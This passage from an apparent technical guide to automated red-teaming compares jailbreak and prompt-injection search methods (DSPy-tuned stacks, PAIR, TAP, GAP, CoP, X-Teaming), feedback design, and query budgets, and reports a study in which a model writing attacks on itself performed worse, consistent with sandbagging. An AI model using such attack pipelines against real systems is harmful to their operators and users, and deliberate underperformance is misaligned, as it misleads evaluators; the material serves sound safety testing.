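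Instructions mattered more when a few examples could not convey all of a task's rules. In one question-answering task, the required format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. The untuned program scored 6%. Tuning the examples alone raised this to 10.4%, tuning the instructions alone to 14.6%, and tuning both to 23.3%. The researchers had to state the rules in the starting instructions, because the optimiser could not yet work out all of them from the data. A tester whose target follows a complicated company policy should probably state the policy's rules in the Attack module's starting instructions.

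An optimiser can also run without changing anything. Dawson's program stores four modules for MIPROv2 to tune, but its code creates new, untuned modules every time it runs, so it never uses the tuned prompts. The log lists eight scores, each either 97.5% or 100%, from a run on two items. Dawson then reports 100% on three items and credits the optimiser. A tester can catch this mistake by reading the prompts the program sends after tuning.

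### The results against Vicuna

Haize Labs measured three conditions, all scored by a language model acting as the judge:

| Prompt sent to the target | ASR |
|---|---|
| The raw harmful request | 10% |
| The output of the five-layer stack | 26% |
| The output of the stack after tuning with MIPRO | 44% |

*DSPy* (Khattab, Zaharia and Potts, 2024), a conference-style poster about the framework, identifies the target as vicuna-7b-v1.5, which has about seven billion parameters.

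Haize Labs wrote that the result was "by no means the SOTA" (state of the art). The company was excited by how little work the result had taken, since it had spent essentially no effort on the architecture or the prompts and had barely adjusted the optimiser except to fit its computing budget. It also believed that this was the first use of a prompt-optimisation framework for red teaming, and probably the deepest program anyone had publicly tuned with DSPy.

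Some later accounts overstate the optimiser's effect. For example, skills.sh attributes a roughly fourfold improvement to optimisation, but that figure compares the tuned stack with raw requests. Tuning itself raised the attack success rate from 26% to 44%, or about 1.7 times.

Even that smaller gain is uncertain, because the table does not give the number of behaviours. If there were 50, the three rates would correspond to 5, 13 and 22 successes, and the gain from tuning would be nine behaviours. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain would be roughly zero to 36 points.

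Both adaptations tune and score the attacker on the same list of behaviours. If Haize Labs did this too, some of the gain may come from prompts that suit those behaviours and would help less with others. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues saw such a drop in a flower-classification task, where the program tuned with MIPRO scored 98.4% on its training items but only 88.6% on new ones. The shop could tune its attacker on 20 of its 40 behaviours and report the ASR on the other 20.

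### How much extra tries could explain

The stack sends the target several messages, so it has more chances to make the target fail than a single raw request does. A tester could use the same number of messages to repeat the raw request and count a success if any reply broke the rule.

Suppose every behaviour had an independent 10% chance of succeeding on each try. Five plain retries would then reach

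1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

This is far above the untuned stack's 26% and close to the tuned stack's 44%. Six tries, to match the six messages that the adaptations send, would give 47%. But the 10% could also mean that a tenth of the behaviours succeed every time and the rest never do, in which case the success rate would stay at 10% after any number of retries.

Most targets fall somewhere in between. If behaviour i has a chance pᵢ of succeeding on each try, the expected ASR after five tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)⁵ over all behaviours. Suppose 30% of the behaviours had a one-in-three chance on each try and the others had none. A single try would give an expected ASR of 10%, and five tries would give 26%, which matches the five-layer stack's ASR without using an attacker or critic.

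How much a retry helps depends partly on the target's settings. Dawson's program runs the target at temperature 0 inside its layers, so the model always chooses the most likely next token. Repeating a message is then almost useless, because the reply will be nearly the same. Under that setting, a better comparison would be five different rewordings of the request, written without any criticism.

If the original stack was judged only on its final prompt, as both adaptations are, it had one chance to succeed rather than five. Repeated tries could not by themselves have produced the 26% in that case, so the final prompts must have been more effective than the raw requests.

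The criticism may not have caused the increase from 10% to 26%. The first row of the table has no attacker, so the increase combines the effect of having a model rewrite the request with the effect of four or five rounds of feedback. A single rewrite might have achieved most of it. To find out, a tester would need at least two more conditions, one with the first Attack module alone and one with several attempts written without criticism, each scored by the judge. The experiment also didn't test letting the attacker look up attempts that had worked before, or the effect of a chain of thought, so it can't show whether either would have made better use of the same number of calls.

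The tuned stack also had the advantage of a larger message budget. With MIPROv2's default batch of 35 behaviours and six messages for each, 20 trials would send 4,200 messages to the target before the final test began. These extra messages are easier to justify if the tester reuses the tuned attacker on many behaviours or on several versions of the target, but a fair comparison would still have to report them. Later sections cover prompt optimisers newer than MIPRO and the rules for comparing pipelines on equal budgets.

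### Joining DSPy with tree search

A fixed chain follows one sequence of attempts, even if the first criticism sends it in a bad direction. TAP, a late-2023 method that branches and prunes, pursues several sequences at once. The Haize Labs post inspired Winninger (2025, *Research note*) to combine the two ideas in roughly 200 lines of code. Winninger had been using TAP to produce test cases for research on how models work internally, and found it slower and less effective on newer models.

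In the combined program, the attacker reasons before it writes, retrieves material from a memory of earlier campaigns, and produces several new attempts from each piece of feedback. Unlike the Haize Labs stack, the program checks every reply and stops at the first success or when it reaches a query limit.

Winninger used MIPROv2 mainly on the evaluator, which decides whether an attempt has worked, after finding that better evaluation consistently led to better attacks. The training data were about 120 attempts, graded from 1 for a complete refusal to 4 for a detailed harmful answer. A strong language model assigned the grades, and Winninger checked some by hand. During tuning, the evaluator received full credit for the exact grade and half credit for a wrong grade on the correct side of the line between safe and unsafe.

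The test used 120 requests and four small open-weight targets without any added defences:

| Target | Raw request | TAP | TAP with DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 12% | 81% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 28% | 41% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9% | 72% | 79% |

The new program was also faster, with a median of 50 seconds per attack on a laptop, compared with about two and a half minutes for TAP.

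These rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks work on large commercial models. TAP's confirmed ASR stayed below 9% in the 2026 study of Anthropic models. In Winninger's program, the attacker model also evaluates whether its own attempts worked.

The comparison with TAP has another weakness. The results in the last column come from an attacker based on Qwen 3 8B, which Winninger had modified to stop refusing to write attacks. With Mistral NeMo as the attacker, the same program reached only 50% on Qwen 3 1.7B and 63% on Qwen 3 4B, both below TAP's results. The note does not specify which attacker TAP used. If TAP's attacker was weaker, that difference could account for the whole improvement.

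## Choosing what feedback shapes the next attack

In the Haize Labs stack, the second Attack module receives a criticism but not the attempt or reply it refers to. A tester can choose what feedback the attacker gets after a failed round: the judge's verdict, a graded score, the target's reply, a written diagnosis or, if the target is an agent, a record of its actions.

### From a verdict to a full record

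| Feedback | What the attacker can do with it | Extra cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Drop the attempt and try another | None, because the judge runs anyway |
| Graded score | Build on the better of two failed attempts | A rubric or reference path that someone has to write and check |
| Target's reply | Respond to the reason the target gave | A longer prompt |
| Written diagnosis | Change the part of the attempt that the critic blames | At least one model call, and the risk of a wrong diagnosis |
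| Record of actions | Change what happens at the step where the agent stopped or made an error | A much longer prompt, and access to the agent's logs |

A verdict alone indicates that an attack failed but not what to change. If the shop's assistant resists 50 attempts, all 50 receive the same verdict, so the attacker has no basis for choosing which one to build on.

A graded score separates different kinds of failure. *T-MAP* (2026), a method for attacking agents, uses four levels: the agent refused, its tool calls produced errors, it completed part of the harmful task, or it completed all of it. The attacker can then tell whether the agent refused the task or accepted it but could not carry it out, which require different changes to the attack. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls final results "sparse and unstable feedback" and raises the score whenever the agent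 makes the next tool call on a reference path to the harmful outcome. If the agent reached that outcome by another route, the score would probably be too low.

The target's reply can contain a useful clue, as in the refund example, but many refusals contain little useful information. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted models' refusals by the reason they gave. Of those refusals, 70% gave ethical reasons, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% cited a policy. The reasons also varied by target. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of cases, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92%.

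An agent's reply can also be misleading. In tests on the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, agents built with two common toolkits, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK, frequently carried out harmful actions and then refused. A critic that saw only the refusal would try to explain why the attack failed, even though it had succeeded.

A record of the agent's actions avoids this mistake, but its value depends on how the attacker uses it. *T-MAP* compares attack methods on GPT-5-mini in five environments, including email and a file system. Each method made 300 attempts per environment, spread over 64 combinations of risk and attack style, and kept the best attempt for each combination. Independent retries led the agent to complete the harmful task in 10.0% of combinations. Refining each attempt using its own record and a diagnosis of its failure raised this only to 15.6%. Adapting successful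 attempts from other combinations, without analyzing any records, reached 32.5%.

The full method reached a 57.8% success rate. Its critic compares a successful attempt with a failed one, and the attacker also consults a running tally of which tool-call sequences have worked. In a separate comparison, removing the tally lowered the success rate from 58.4% to 45.7% and nearly doubled the share of runs that ended in tool errors. Removing the critic's diagnosis lowered it to 49.8% and increased refusals. The tally therefore contributed more to the success rate than the diagnosis did. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, served as attacker, critic and judge in these tests, although its grades agreed fairly well with human grades on 96 samples.

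Every diagnosis also takes money and time that could go toward more attempts. In *When Search Goes Wrong* (2025), which tested models that search the web, the cost of refinement grew almost linearly with the number of rounds. For harassment, ten rounds cost $2.22 per 100 queries and took about 75 seconds per query.

### Letting the target explain its own failure

In October 2026, Kang and colleagues published a test of which model should write the criticism and which should act on it. In their two equations, given in the first section, the critic produces the criticism cₖ, and the attacker uses it to write the next attempt.

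An outside critic sees only the parts of the record that the pipeline copies into its prompt. Kang and colleagues' alternative is to ask the target for the criticism in the session where the attempt failed:

cₖ ~ p(· | hₖ, ρ)

Here p is the target model, hₖ is everything in its session after attempt k, and ρ is the request for criticism. In response to ρ, the target should identify the decision at which the attack failed, the instruction, constraint or observation responsible, and what the next attempt would need to change. In the refund search, the tester would add one more message to the kettle conversation, asking the assistant why it had offered to open a request. The pipeline then passes only the answer to the attacker.

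The researchers compared three ways of assigning the roles. Each comparison used one underlying model as the target, critic and attacker, so a more capable critic or attacker cannot explain the differences.

| Critic | Attacker | ASR, direct misuse | ASR, indirect injection | ASR, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
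| Target's session | Target's session | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

The tasks come from DTap's benchmark, which has 3,876 red-teaming tasks in 14 domains. Kang and colleagues used four: telecom, office workflows, customer records and code. DTap's coded checks, described earlier, determine whether an attack succeeded. In direct misuse, the user gives the agent a harmful instruction. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in material that the agent reads while doing a legitimate task.

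Self-criticism improved indirect injection attacks more than direct misuse attacks. An indirect injection can fail because the agent never opened the planted text, noticed and ignored it, or followed it until a tool failed. An outside critic that sees only the final result can't tell which of these happened. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with Google ADK, self-criticism raised the ASR from 26.8% to 43.0% on indirect injection, but only from 42.5% to 43.5% on direct misuse.

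Part of the benefit seems to come from the target's reasoning. Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the session, kept the rest of the interaction and asked for the criticism again. With Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, the ASR fell from 31% to 17% for indirect injection and from 42% to 25% for direct misuse. With GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, it fell from 82% to 67% and from 71% to 65%, respectively. The same GPT-5.1 agent had rates of 66.1% and 85.5% in the main test, rather than 82% and 71%, so the two tests probably used different tasks or settings. The result applies only to systems that make their reasoning available to the critic.

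The advantage of self-criticism is less certain than it appears in the table. The paper does not report the number of rounds, the number of tasks behind the main rates, or whether the researchers repeated the runs. If each set-up had 500 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error on the 5.9-point gain would be about six points. Self-criticism produced gains for all three agents and both kinds of attack, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the paper mistakenly prints identical figures by type of harm for telecom and workflow, although it reports gains on direct misuse of 2.4 points for one and 22.3 for the other.

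Self-criticism also adds a call to the target after every failed attempt. With a fixed number of target queries, a pipeline with an outside critic could make nearly twice as many attempts. The paper does not test whether those extra attempts would close the gap.

### When the target writes the attacks too

The difference between the second and third set-ups is much larger. When the target's session also wrote the next attempt, the overall ASR fell by 17 points. Refusals occurred in 47.8% of tasks, up from 13.9%, and in 33.0% of steps, up from 10.1%.

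Gemini 3.1 Pro refused on 71% to 80% of tasks in all three set-ups. GPT-5.1 in the OpenClaw framework almost never refused when a separate attacker wrote the attempts, but refused on 84.0% of tasks when it had to write them itself. Some of these searches must still have succeeded, because its ASR was 56.7% for direct misuse and 42.7% for indirect injection.

GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK is the hardest case to explain. When it wrote its own attacks, it refused on only 3.6% of tasks, yet its ASR fell from 85.5% to 60.6% for direct misuse and from 66.1% to 44.1% for indirect injection. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but add that a motive can't be inferred from weak attempts.

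Their caution is justified, because the third set-up changed more than the model's willingness. The separate attacker worked in a session designed for finding attacks, where it could see earlier attempts and their outcomes, while the target's session was filled with its earlier task. A model could easily write weaker attacks in the target's session even while trying its best. A refusal detector might also miss evasive answers that contain no open refusal.

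A tester could separate these explanations by repeating the comparison with a harmless rule, such as "never mention the colour blue". If the target still wrote much weaker attempts than a separate attacker, harmful intent could not be the reason. Copying the target's full context into a separate attacker session would show whether the context weakens the attempts.

Whatever the cause, GPT-5.1 faced a worse attacker in the runs with the lower ASR, and its own defenses were no better. A developer who uses each new model as both target and attacker could therefore see the ASR fall between releases only because the newer model is less willing or able to write attacks. AI4I chose an uncensored open-weight attacker for its study of Anthropic models to keep the attacker's refusals from distorting the results. The tester should at least count the attacker's refusals separately from the target's.

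If the target writes the criticism, a new version that explains its failures less clearly would look more robust, even with the attacker kept fixed. To compare versions, the shop should also run an outside critic.

Results on the newer GPT-5.5 support the division of roles but weaken the claim that a target is a poor attacker. On a selected subset of tasks, self-criticism with a separate attacker had the highest ASR in all four combinations of framework and attack type. However, using the target as both critic and attacker beat the fully external set-up in three of the four.

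### Rewriting without a diagnosis

At the other extreme, a model can rewrite failed attempts without knowing why they failed. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) produced a large set of test prompts this way. An attacker model wrote each prompt from the viewpoint of an invented person, such as an engineer. A trained verifier then scored the prompt by predicting how many of six small models would answer it harmfully. The attacker rewrote low-scoring prompts, but it received only the old prompt, the persona, a note that the prompt had failed and the same general advice every time.

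To test this step, Diao and colleagues took 50,000 prompts with a score of 0 and rewrote them for three rounds, keeping any that reached 5 or 6. With Mistral Large as the attacker, the rounds produced 618, 611 and 613 such prompts. The prompts from the first round had an ASR of 61.5% on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, compared with 6.0% for their original versions.

Part of that 55-point difference comes from how the researchers selected the prompts. They chose the rewritten prompts for their high scores and the originals for their low ones. The comparison leaves out the first round's rewrites that scored below 5, which were about 99% of them. A fairer test would compare the number of high-scoring prompts among 50,000 rewrites with the number among 50,000 new prompts.

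The paper's figures conflict on whether rewriting prompts is more productive than starting again. In one experiment, 373 of 100,000 newly written prompts scored 5 or 6, which would make a round of rewriting about three times as productive as starting again. Elsewhere, the paper reports 1,944 out of 50,000 for Mistral Large, which would make rewriting less productive. The second figure may include rewritten prompts, since the three rounds together produced 1,842. If so, rewriting did help even without a diagnosis, but the experiment can't show how much a diagnosis would have added.

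### Vague criticism and invented causes

A diagnosis is useful only if it is specific and at least roughly true. "The customer asked for a decision, so the assistant applied its policy" fits only some failed attempts on the shop's assistant and identifies something the attacker can change, whereas "Make the message more persuasive" would fit any of them. In the Self-Refine experiments described earlier, specific criticism also helped ChatGPT more than generic criticism when it had to reverse a text's sentiment.

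Vague criticism is easy to spot in the logs because the critic produces nearly the same text for different behaviours. The tester can check for it by swapping the criticisms of two attempts and seeing whether each still makes sense. Another sign is that the attacker rewords the whole prompt but keeps the feature that led the target to resist.

A specific criticism can be wrong, because a critic asked for a cause will usually name one even if no single cause exists. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 596 ordinary failures by customer-service agents in simulated airline and retail tasks. They replayed each run to find the first action after which the agent could no longer reach the correct result. Only 66 failures (11%) had such an action. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early. Failed attacks may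 have a clear cause more often, especially when the target refuses immediately.

Asking the target does not guarantee a true answer either. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped a second model predict what the first would do. But even the best models' explanations corrected only about a third of the second model's wrong predictions.

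Better results do not prove that the feedback was correct. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve its prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. Basing the feedback on deliberately wrong answers in some runs caused no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three tasks, though the experiment could have missed small effects. The researchers think the feedback mostly led to general improvements, such as telling the model to reason step by step, and rarely added information about a particular question. An attacker might likewise improve after false criticism simply because it gets another try.

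An invented cause may refer to an instruction, message or tool call that is not in the record, and a program can check for this. If the reference is real, the tester can change only the part the critic blames and run the attempt several times. If the target responds as before, the diagnosis was probably wrong or incomplete. Storing diagnoses separately from observations, as *Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does, also helps ensure that guesses are not mistaken for facts in later rounds.

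### Drift from the objective

Criticism can also lead to a rewrite that scores higher but no longer tests the original question. In one example from AutoRed, the original prompt was about controversial strategies for securing energy resources, while the rewrite was about unregulated investments in the energy sector. The score rose from 0 to 5. The judge checked only whether a reply was harmful, so it could not detect the change of question.

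*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) measured this kind of drift in Petri, a tool in which an auditor model builds a simulated situation to test a target. Before each of the auditor's actions, a copy of the target criticised the plan and suggested how to make it look more like real use. More rounds of criticism made the tests more realistic, but the auditor kept less closely to its assigned objective.

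The drift was fastest with GPT-5.5, which served as target, critic and selector of the best version. To find out which role was responsible, the researchers replaced it with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The auditor returned to its objective only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. About 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms had taken the objective into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to give advice on high-stakes actions, which left more of the original plan intact. The role comparison used only ten audits per condition. The critic's instructions were also to increase realism, so a critic asked to explain a failed attack might cause less drift.

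The simplest precaution is to give both the critic and the attacker the original behaviour in every round, as the Haize Labs stack does. To detect drift in the logs, the tester can have a separate model rate how well each attempt still matches that behaviour, then plot the ratings by round. If the search for a false refund promise ends with the assistant insulting the customer, the shop should record the insult as a different failure and continue searching for the promise.

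### Fixation on one idea

An attacker can also stay on the objective but keep trying the same approach. In the *T-MAP* tests, refining each attempt from its own record succeeded mostly in a few combinations of risk and attack style. *InteractBench* (2026) found a similar limit in programming. Feedback helped models fix errors that prevented their programs from running, but five rounds of refinement solved fewer problems than five independent tries. Many of the remaining failures required a different solution, and feedback on the old one did little to help the model find it.

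The ASR can hide fixation because a narrow attacker may still be successful. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, using only the judge's verdict as a reward. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attempts for each of 26 behaviours. Tava compared their variety with that of the untrained attacker's attempts:

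ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

In this formula for attack diversity retention, d_b(u) is the average difference in meaning between pairs of attempts on behaviour b after update u, measured with an embedding model. A retention of 1 means the attacker has kept all of its original variety. After 24 updates, retention in three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the share of behaviours on which the first attempt succeeded had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety increased at first, so an early check would have missed the later loss.

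The same measure works for a refinement loop that does not train the attacker. The tester can compare attempts from later rounds with those from the first few and count near-duplicates. If the attempts become more alike while the verdicts stay negative, more criticism of the same idea is unlikely to help. *Active Attacks* (2025), another training method, periodically resets the attacker's weights to make it look for new weaknesses. In a refinement loop, the tester can start a new attacker session with only a short list of failed approaches instead of the old criticisms.

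## Setting the number of rounds and branches and when to stop

When an attempt fails, the attacker can revise it or start again with a new idea. The tester sets the balance between the two by choosing the structure of the search. In a single chain, the attacker revises one attempt repeatedly. With several independent chains, it starts each one from a new attempt and shares no information between them. In a tree, it writes several revisions of each attempt and drops the weak ones. In a graph, it does the same but also uses what it learns in one branch to improve the others.

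### Many short chains

The standard chain is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. It repeats four steps:

1. The attacker receives the behaviour and writes an attempt.
2. The target answers it, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. The judge reads the attempt and the reply and gives a verdict.
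4. After a failure, the attempt, reply and verdict go into the attacker's conversation history. The attacker writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new attempt.

In PAIR, the attacker criticises and rewrites in the same call, so there is no separate critic. A later section covers how much this written reasoning helps. A chain ends at the first success or after K rounds. With N chains in parallel, testing one behaviour takes at most N × K target queries.

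Chao and colleagues used 30 chains of 3 rounds, or up to 90 queries. They had also tried chains of up to 12 rounds against Vicuna, where most successes came on the first or second query and later rounds added fewer and fewer. With more than 50 rounds, results got worse because the attacker became stuck in a loop. The easiest behaviours are elicited first, which leaves a harder set for later rounds, so the early successes don't prove that revision stops working after two rounds.

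On 100 behaviours, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and 0% against Claude 2. These models all predate 2025. The reported average of 23.7 queries for GPT-4 covers only successful searches. A tester planning a query budget needs the average over all behaviours, which was about 58 if every failed search used all 90 queries.

### A tree that drops weak branches

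Thirty chains are not necessarily thirty different ideas. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, found that many of PAIR's opening attempts followed nearly identical strategies, probably because every chain started from the same history. Most of its attempts had also drifted off topic. Their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), addresses both problems:

1. The attacker writes b revisions of each attempt it has kept.
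2. An evaluator model removes revisions that no longer ask for what the behaviour specifies. The target never sees these.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. Otherwise, only the w attempts with the highest scores go on to the next round.

The search runs for up to d rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues set b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10, so the first round has 4 attempts, the second 16 and each later one 40. Ten full rounds would send 340 queries if the evaluator removed nothing as off topic. The paper gives a simpler upper limit of w × b × d = 400.

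The table shows results on 50 requests. Here the query averages include failed searches.

| Target | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: queries | TAP: ASR | TAP: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

PAIR averaged exactly 60.0 queries on Llama 2, where it never succeeded, so its limit was apparently 60. TAP could continue for much longer, so part of its advantage on Claude 3 Opus may come from the extra queries. On the GPT models, TAP needed fewer queries on average, although its hardest searches could still exceed 60.

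Mehrotra and colleagues also removed one feature at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the ASR fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated each search 40 times and counted any success. Without the off-topic check, the ASR fell to 72%, and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Off-topic attempts can take up all ten places and push out the relevant ones. One off-topic attempt also raised the chance that the next would be off topic, to as much as 50%.

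TAP's large lead may not hold on current models. In the AI4I study described earlier, TAP's confirmed ASR on Opus 4.8 was only slightly above that of a partial run of PAIR.

### Branches that share what they learn

In TAP, a useful idea found in one branch is not available to the other branches or to the search for the next behaviour. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (GAP; Schwartz, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) adds a shared memory. GAP keeps TAP's branching and both kinds of pruning, but stores the highest-scoring sequences of attempts from all branches and all earlier behaviours. It gives the attacker the ten best each time the attacker writes a prompt. With five revisions per attempt, three attempts kept per round and five rounds, a search sends at most 65 queries.

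The paper's main result is an average ASR of 98.7% on three targets, compared with 82.7% for TAP, but GAP used a much larger attacker model for this result. With TAP's own attacker, GAP reached 94.7% and needed an average of 10.8 queries instead of 19.1. GAP raised the ASR from 74% to 96% on Gemma 9B and from 78% to 92% on GPT-3.5, but on Qwen 7B both methods reached 96% and GAP only reduced the number of queries.

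If the attacker's memory carries over from one behaviour to the next, the results depend on the order of the tests. When the shop tests 40 behaviours in sequence, the attacker has already learned from 39 of them by the time it reaches the last. This is useful for finding as many failures as possible. To compare two versions of the assistant, the shop should clear the memory before testing each one and test the behaviours in the same order.

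A tester can also limit sharing to a single search. In *Graph of Attacks* (2025), the attacker receives the exchanges within a set distance of the target's last response, including those on neighbouring branches, so that it repeats fewer of those branches' failures.

### Revising the latest attempt or the best so far

Suppose the shop's assistant gives three replies, scored on a ten-point scale. The first scores 3, the second, which says a refund is likely, scores 6, and the third, which recites the policy, scores 2. A pipeline that always revises the latest attempt would now work on the third, while one that revises the best attempt so far would return to the second.

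Xiong, Chen and Ho (2025), in *CoP*, use the best-so-far rule. Their attacker writes an initial attempt, which becomes the current best, P\*, with score s\*. In each round it revises P\* by combining techniques from a list that people wrote in advance. If the score s of the new attempt is higher, the new attempt takes over:

if s > s\*, then P\* ← P and s\* ← s

Otherwise P\* stays the same. The judge also rates how similar each attempt is to the original request, and the algorithm discards any attempt that gets the lowest rating. The paper's text instead describes restarting the whole pipeline in this case, so anyone copying the method has to choose between the two.

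The rule prevents one bad revision from undoing earlier progress, but it relies on a score that distinguishes between failures. If the target refuses everything, every reply scores 1 and the attacker rewrites the same first attempt each time. A single mistaken high score can also keep the attacker revising a poor attempt until the budget runs out. Scoring a new best attempt a second time before adopting it reduces that risk. TAP keeps ten attempts, so one wrong score matters less.

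CoP's results provide little evidence of how well the rule works. Its successful searches averaged 1.5 queries on GPT-4 Turbo and 1.4 on Gemini Pro 1.5, so most ended before there was much to revise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a better test, with successful searches averaging 16 queries and an ASR of 38% on 50 requests. But Xiong and colleagues did not also run a version of the search that revised the latest attempt.

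### From one round to ten

*When Search Goes Wrong* measured how raising the maximum number of rounds affected red-teaming of models that search the web. It counted a test as successful if the model cited a harmful page, even if the model's own answer was harmless. As the maximum rose from 1 round to 10, the success rate for harassment rose from 34.6% to 73.8%. Rates also rose in the other four categories.

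On average, each of the nine extra rounds added 4.4 percentage points. As with the Haize Labs stack, some of this gain could come from the extra tries alone. The experiment did not include a condition with ten fresh attempts, which would have helped show how much the criticism added. Two detectors checked each page and either could record a success, so false alarms may also have accumulated over the rounds.

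The same study suggests that a better first attempt can save rounds. An attacker trained on earlier successful attempts reached 80.5% across all categories at $1.50 per 100 queries. The same model without training or examples reached 31.1% and cost $4.10, because it needed more refinement.

### Conversations with several turns

All the searches so far send one message per round. Instead of revising that message, the attacker can hold a conversation, choosing each new message based on the target's replies while the whole exchange stays in the target's context. This suits failures that build up gradually. For example, a customer might first get the shop's assistant to agree that the kettle is faulty, then that faulty goods qualify for a refund, and only then ask when the money will arrive.

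A conversation can also surround the loop, with revision of individual messages inside it. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, divide this work among four roles:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Planner | Writes several plans for a conversation, each with a persona, a setting and a series of steps |
| Attacker | Writes the next message, given the plan, the conversation and the scores so far |
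| Verifier (the judge) | Scores each reply from 1 to 5 |
| Prompt Optimizer (a critic that also rewrites) | Revises a message when the score falls |

If the score stays the same or rises, the conversation moves to the next step of its plan. If it falls, the Prompt Optimizer can rewrite the message up to four times. The Planner extends a plan that runs out before the turn limit. A score of 5 at any point ends the search. A conversation in which every reply scores 1 never triggers a rewrite because its score never falls. Rewriting therefore can't help a plan that fails from the start, which is why the pipeline needs several plans.

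The usual settings were ten plans, seven turns and four rewrites. If every rewrite goes to the target, one behaviour can take up to 10 × 7 × 5 = 350 queries. Rahman and colleagues varied one setting at a time against a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist multi-turn attacks:

| Setting varied | ASR |
|---|---|
| 10 / 40 / 50 plans | 70.7% / 97.6% / 97.6% |
| 2 / 8 / 10 turns | 19.5% / 92.7% / 87.8% |
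| 0 / 1 / 2 / 4 rewrites | 70.7% / 92.7% / 97.6% / 90.2% |

The rates move in steps of about 2.4 points, which suggests about 41 test items. If so, the decline from two rewrites to four is only three items, and the decline from eight turns to ten is only two. Results may also vary considerably between runs. Ten plans with no rewriting gave 70.7% with seven turns and 92.7% with eight, and one more turn is unlikely to add 22 points.

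X-Teaming depends heavily on a large budget. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran it with up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most 10 and no restarts. Its ASR fell from 56.6% to 31.8% on GPT-5, and by between 16 and 31 points on each of four targets. The ASR of Crescendo, which follows one fixed strategy and adapts each message to the conversation, changed by no more than 5 points.

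Random sampling may also provide variety without written plans. Zhang and colleagues tested X-Teaming and Crescendo under the same rules for rewriting and restarting. X-Teaming used prepared plans, while Crescendo repeated a single strategy, with random sampling making the runs differ. Crescendo reached a high ASR within the first few runs, and X-Teaming caught up only as it tried more plans.

Trees can also branch over conversation turns. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) describes a search that extends several conversations in parallel and drops those with low scores. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) uses such a tree to train an attacker. In its experiments, branching raised the ASR by an average of 9.8 points, while removing all pruning lowered it by an average of 25%.

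To rewrite a turn or branch from it, the tester must return the conversation to an earlier state. This is easy through an API where the tester resends the whole history with each query. A customer in the shop's chat window cannot unsend a message, so they would have to start over and repeat the earlier turns. The tester should therefore replay the final conversation from the beginning in the real product before reporting it.

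### Sixty queries in three shapes

Suppose the shop allows 60 target queries for one behaviour. It could run one chain of 60 rounds, 20 chains of 3 rounds, or a tree that revises each attempt four ways and keeps the best four attempts after each round. If an off-topic check removes a quarter of the tree's attempts before they reach the target, the tree sends 3 attempts in the first round, 9 in the second and 12 in each of the next four, for a total of 60.

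Each attempt needs one attacker call, and each reply needs one judge call. A separate critic writes one criticism for every attempt that the attacker will revise. If nothing succeeds, the totals are:

| | One chain of 60 | 20 chains of 3 | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target queries | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Attacker calls | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Critic calls | 59 | 40 | 19 |
| Off-topic checks | 0 | 0 | 80 |
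| Judge calls | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **All calls** | **239** | **220** | **299** |
| Rounds in sequence | 60 | 3 | 6 |
| Opening attempts sent | 1 | 20 | 3 |

The tree makes 36% more calls than the short chains for the same number of target queries, so it makes most sense when calls to the target are the expensive or rate-limited ones. If a round takes 20 seconds and calls within a round can run in parallel, the single chain takes 20 minutes, the short chains take one minute and the tree takes two minutes.

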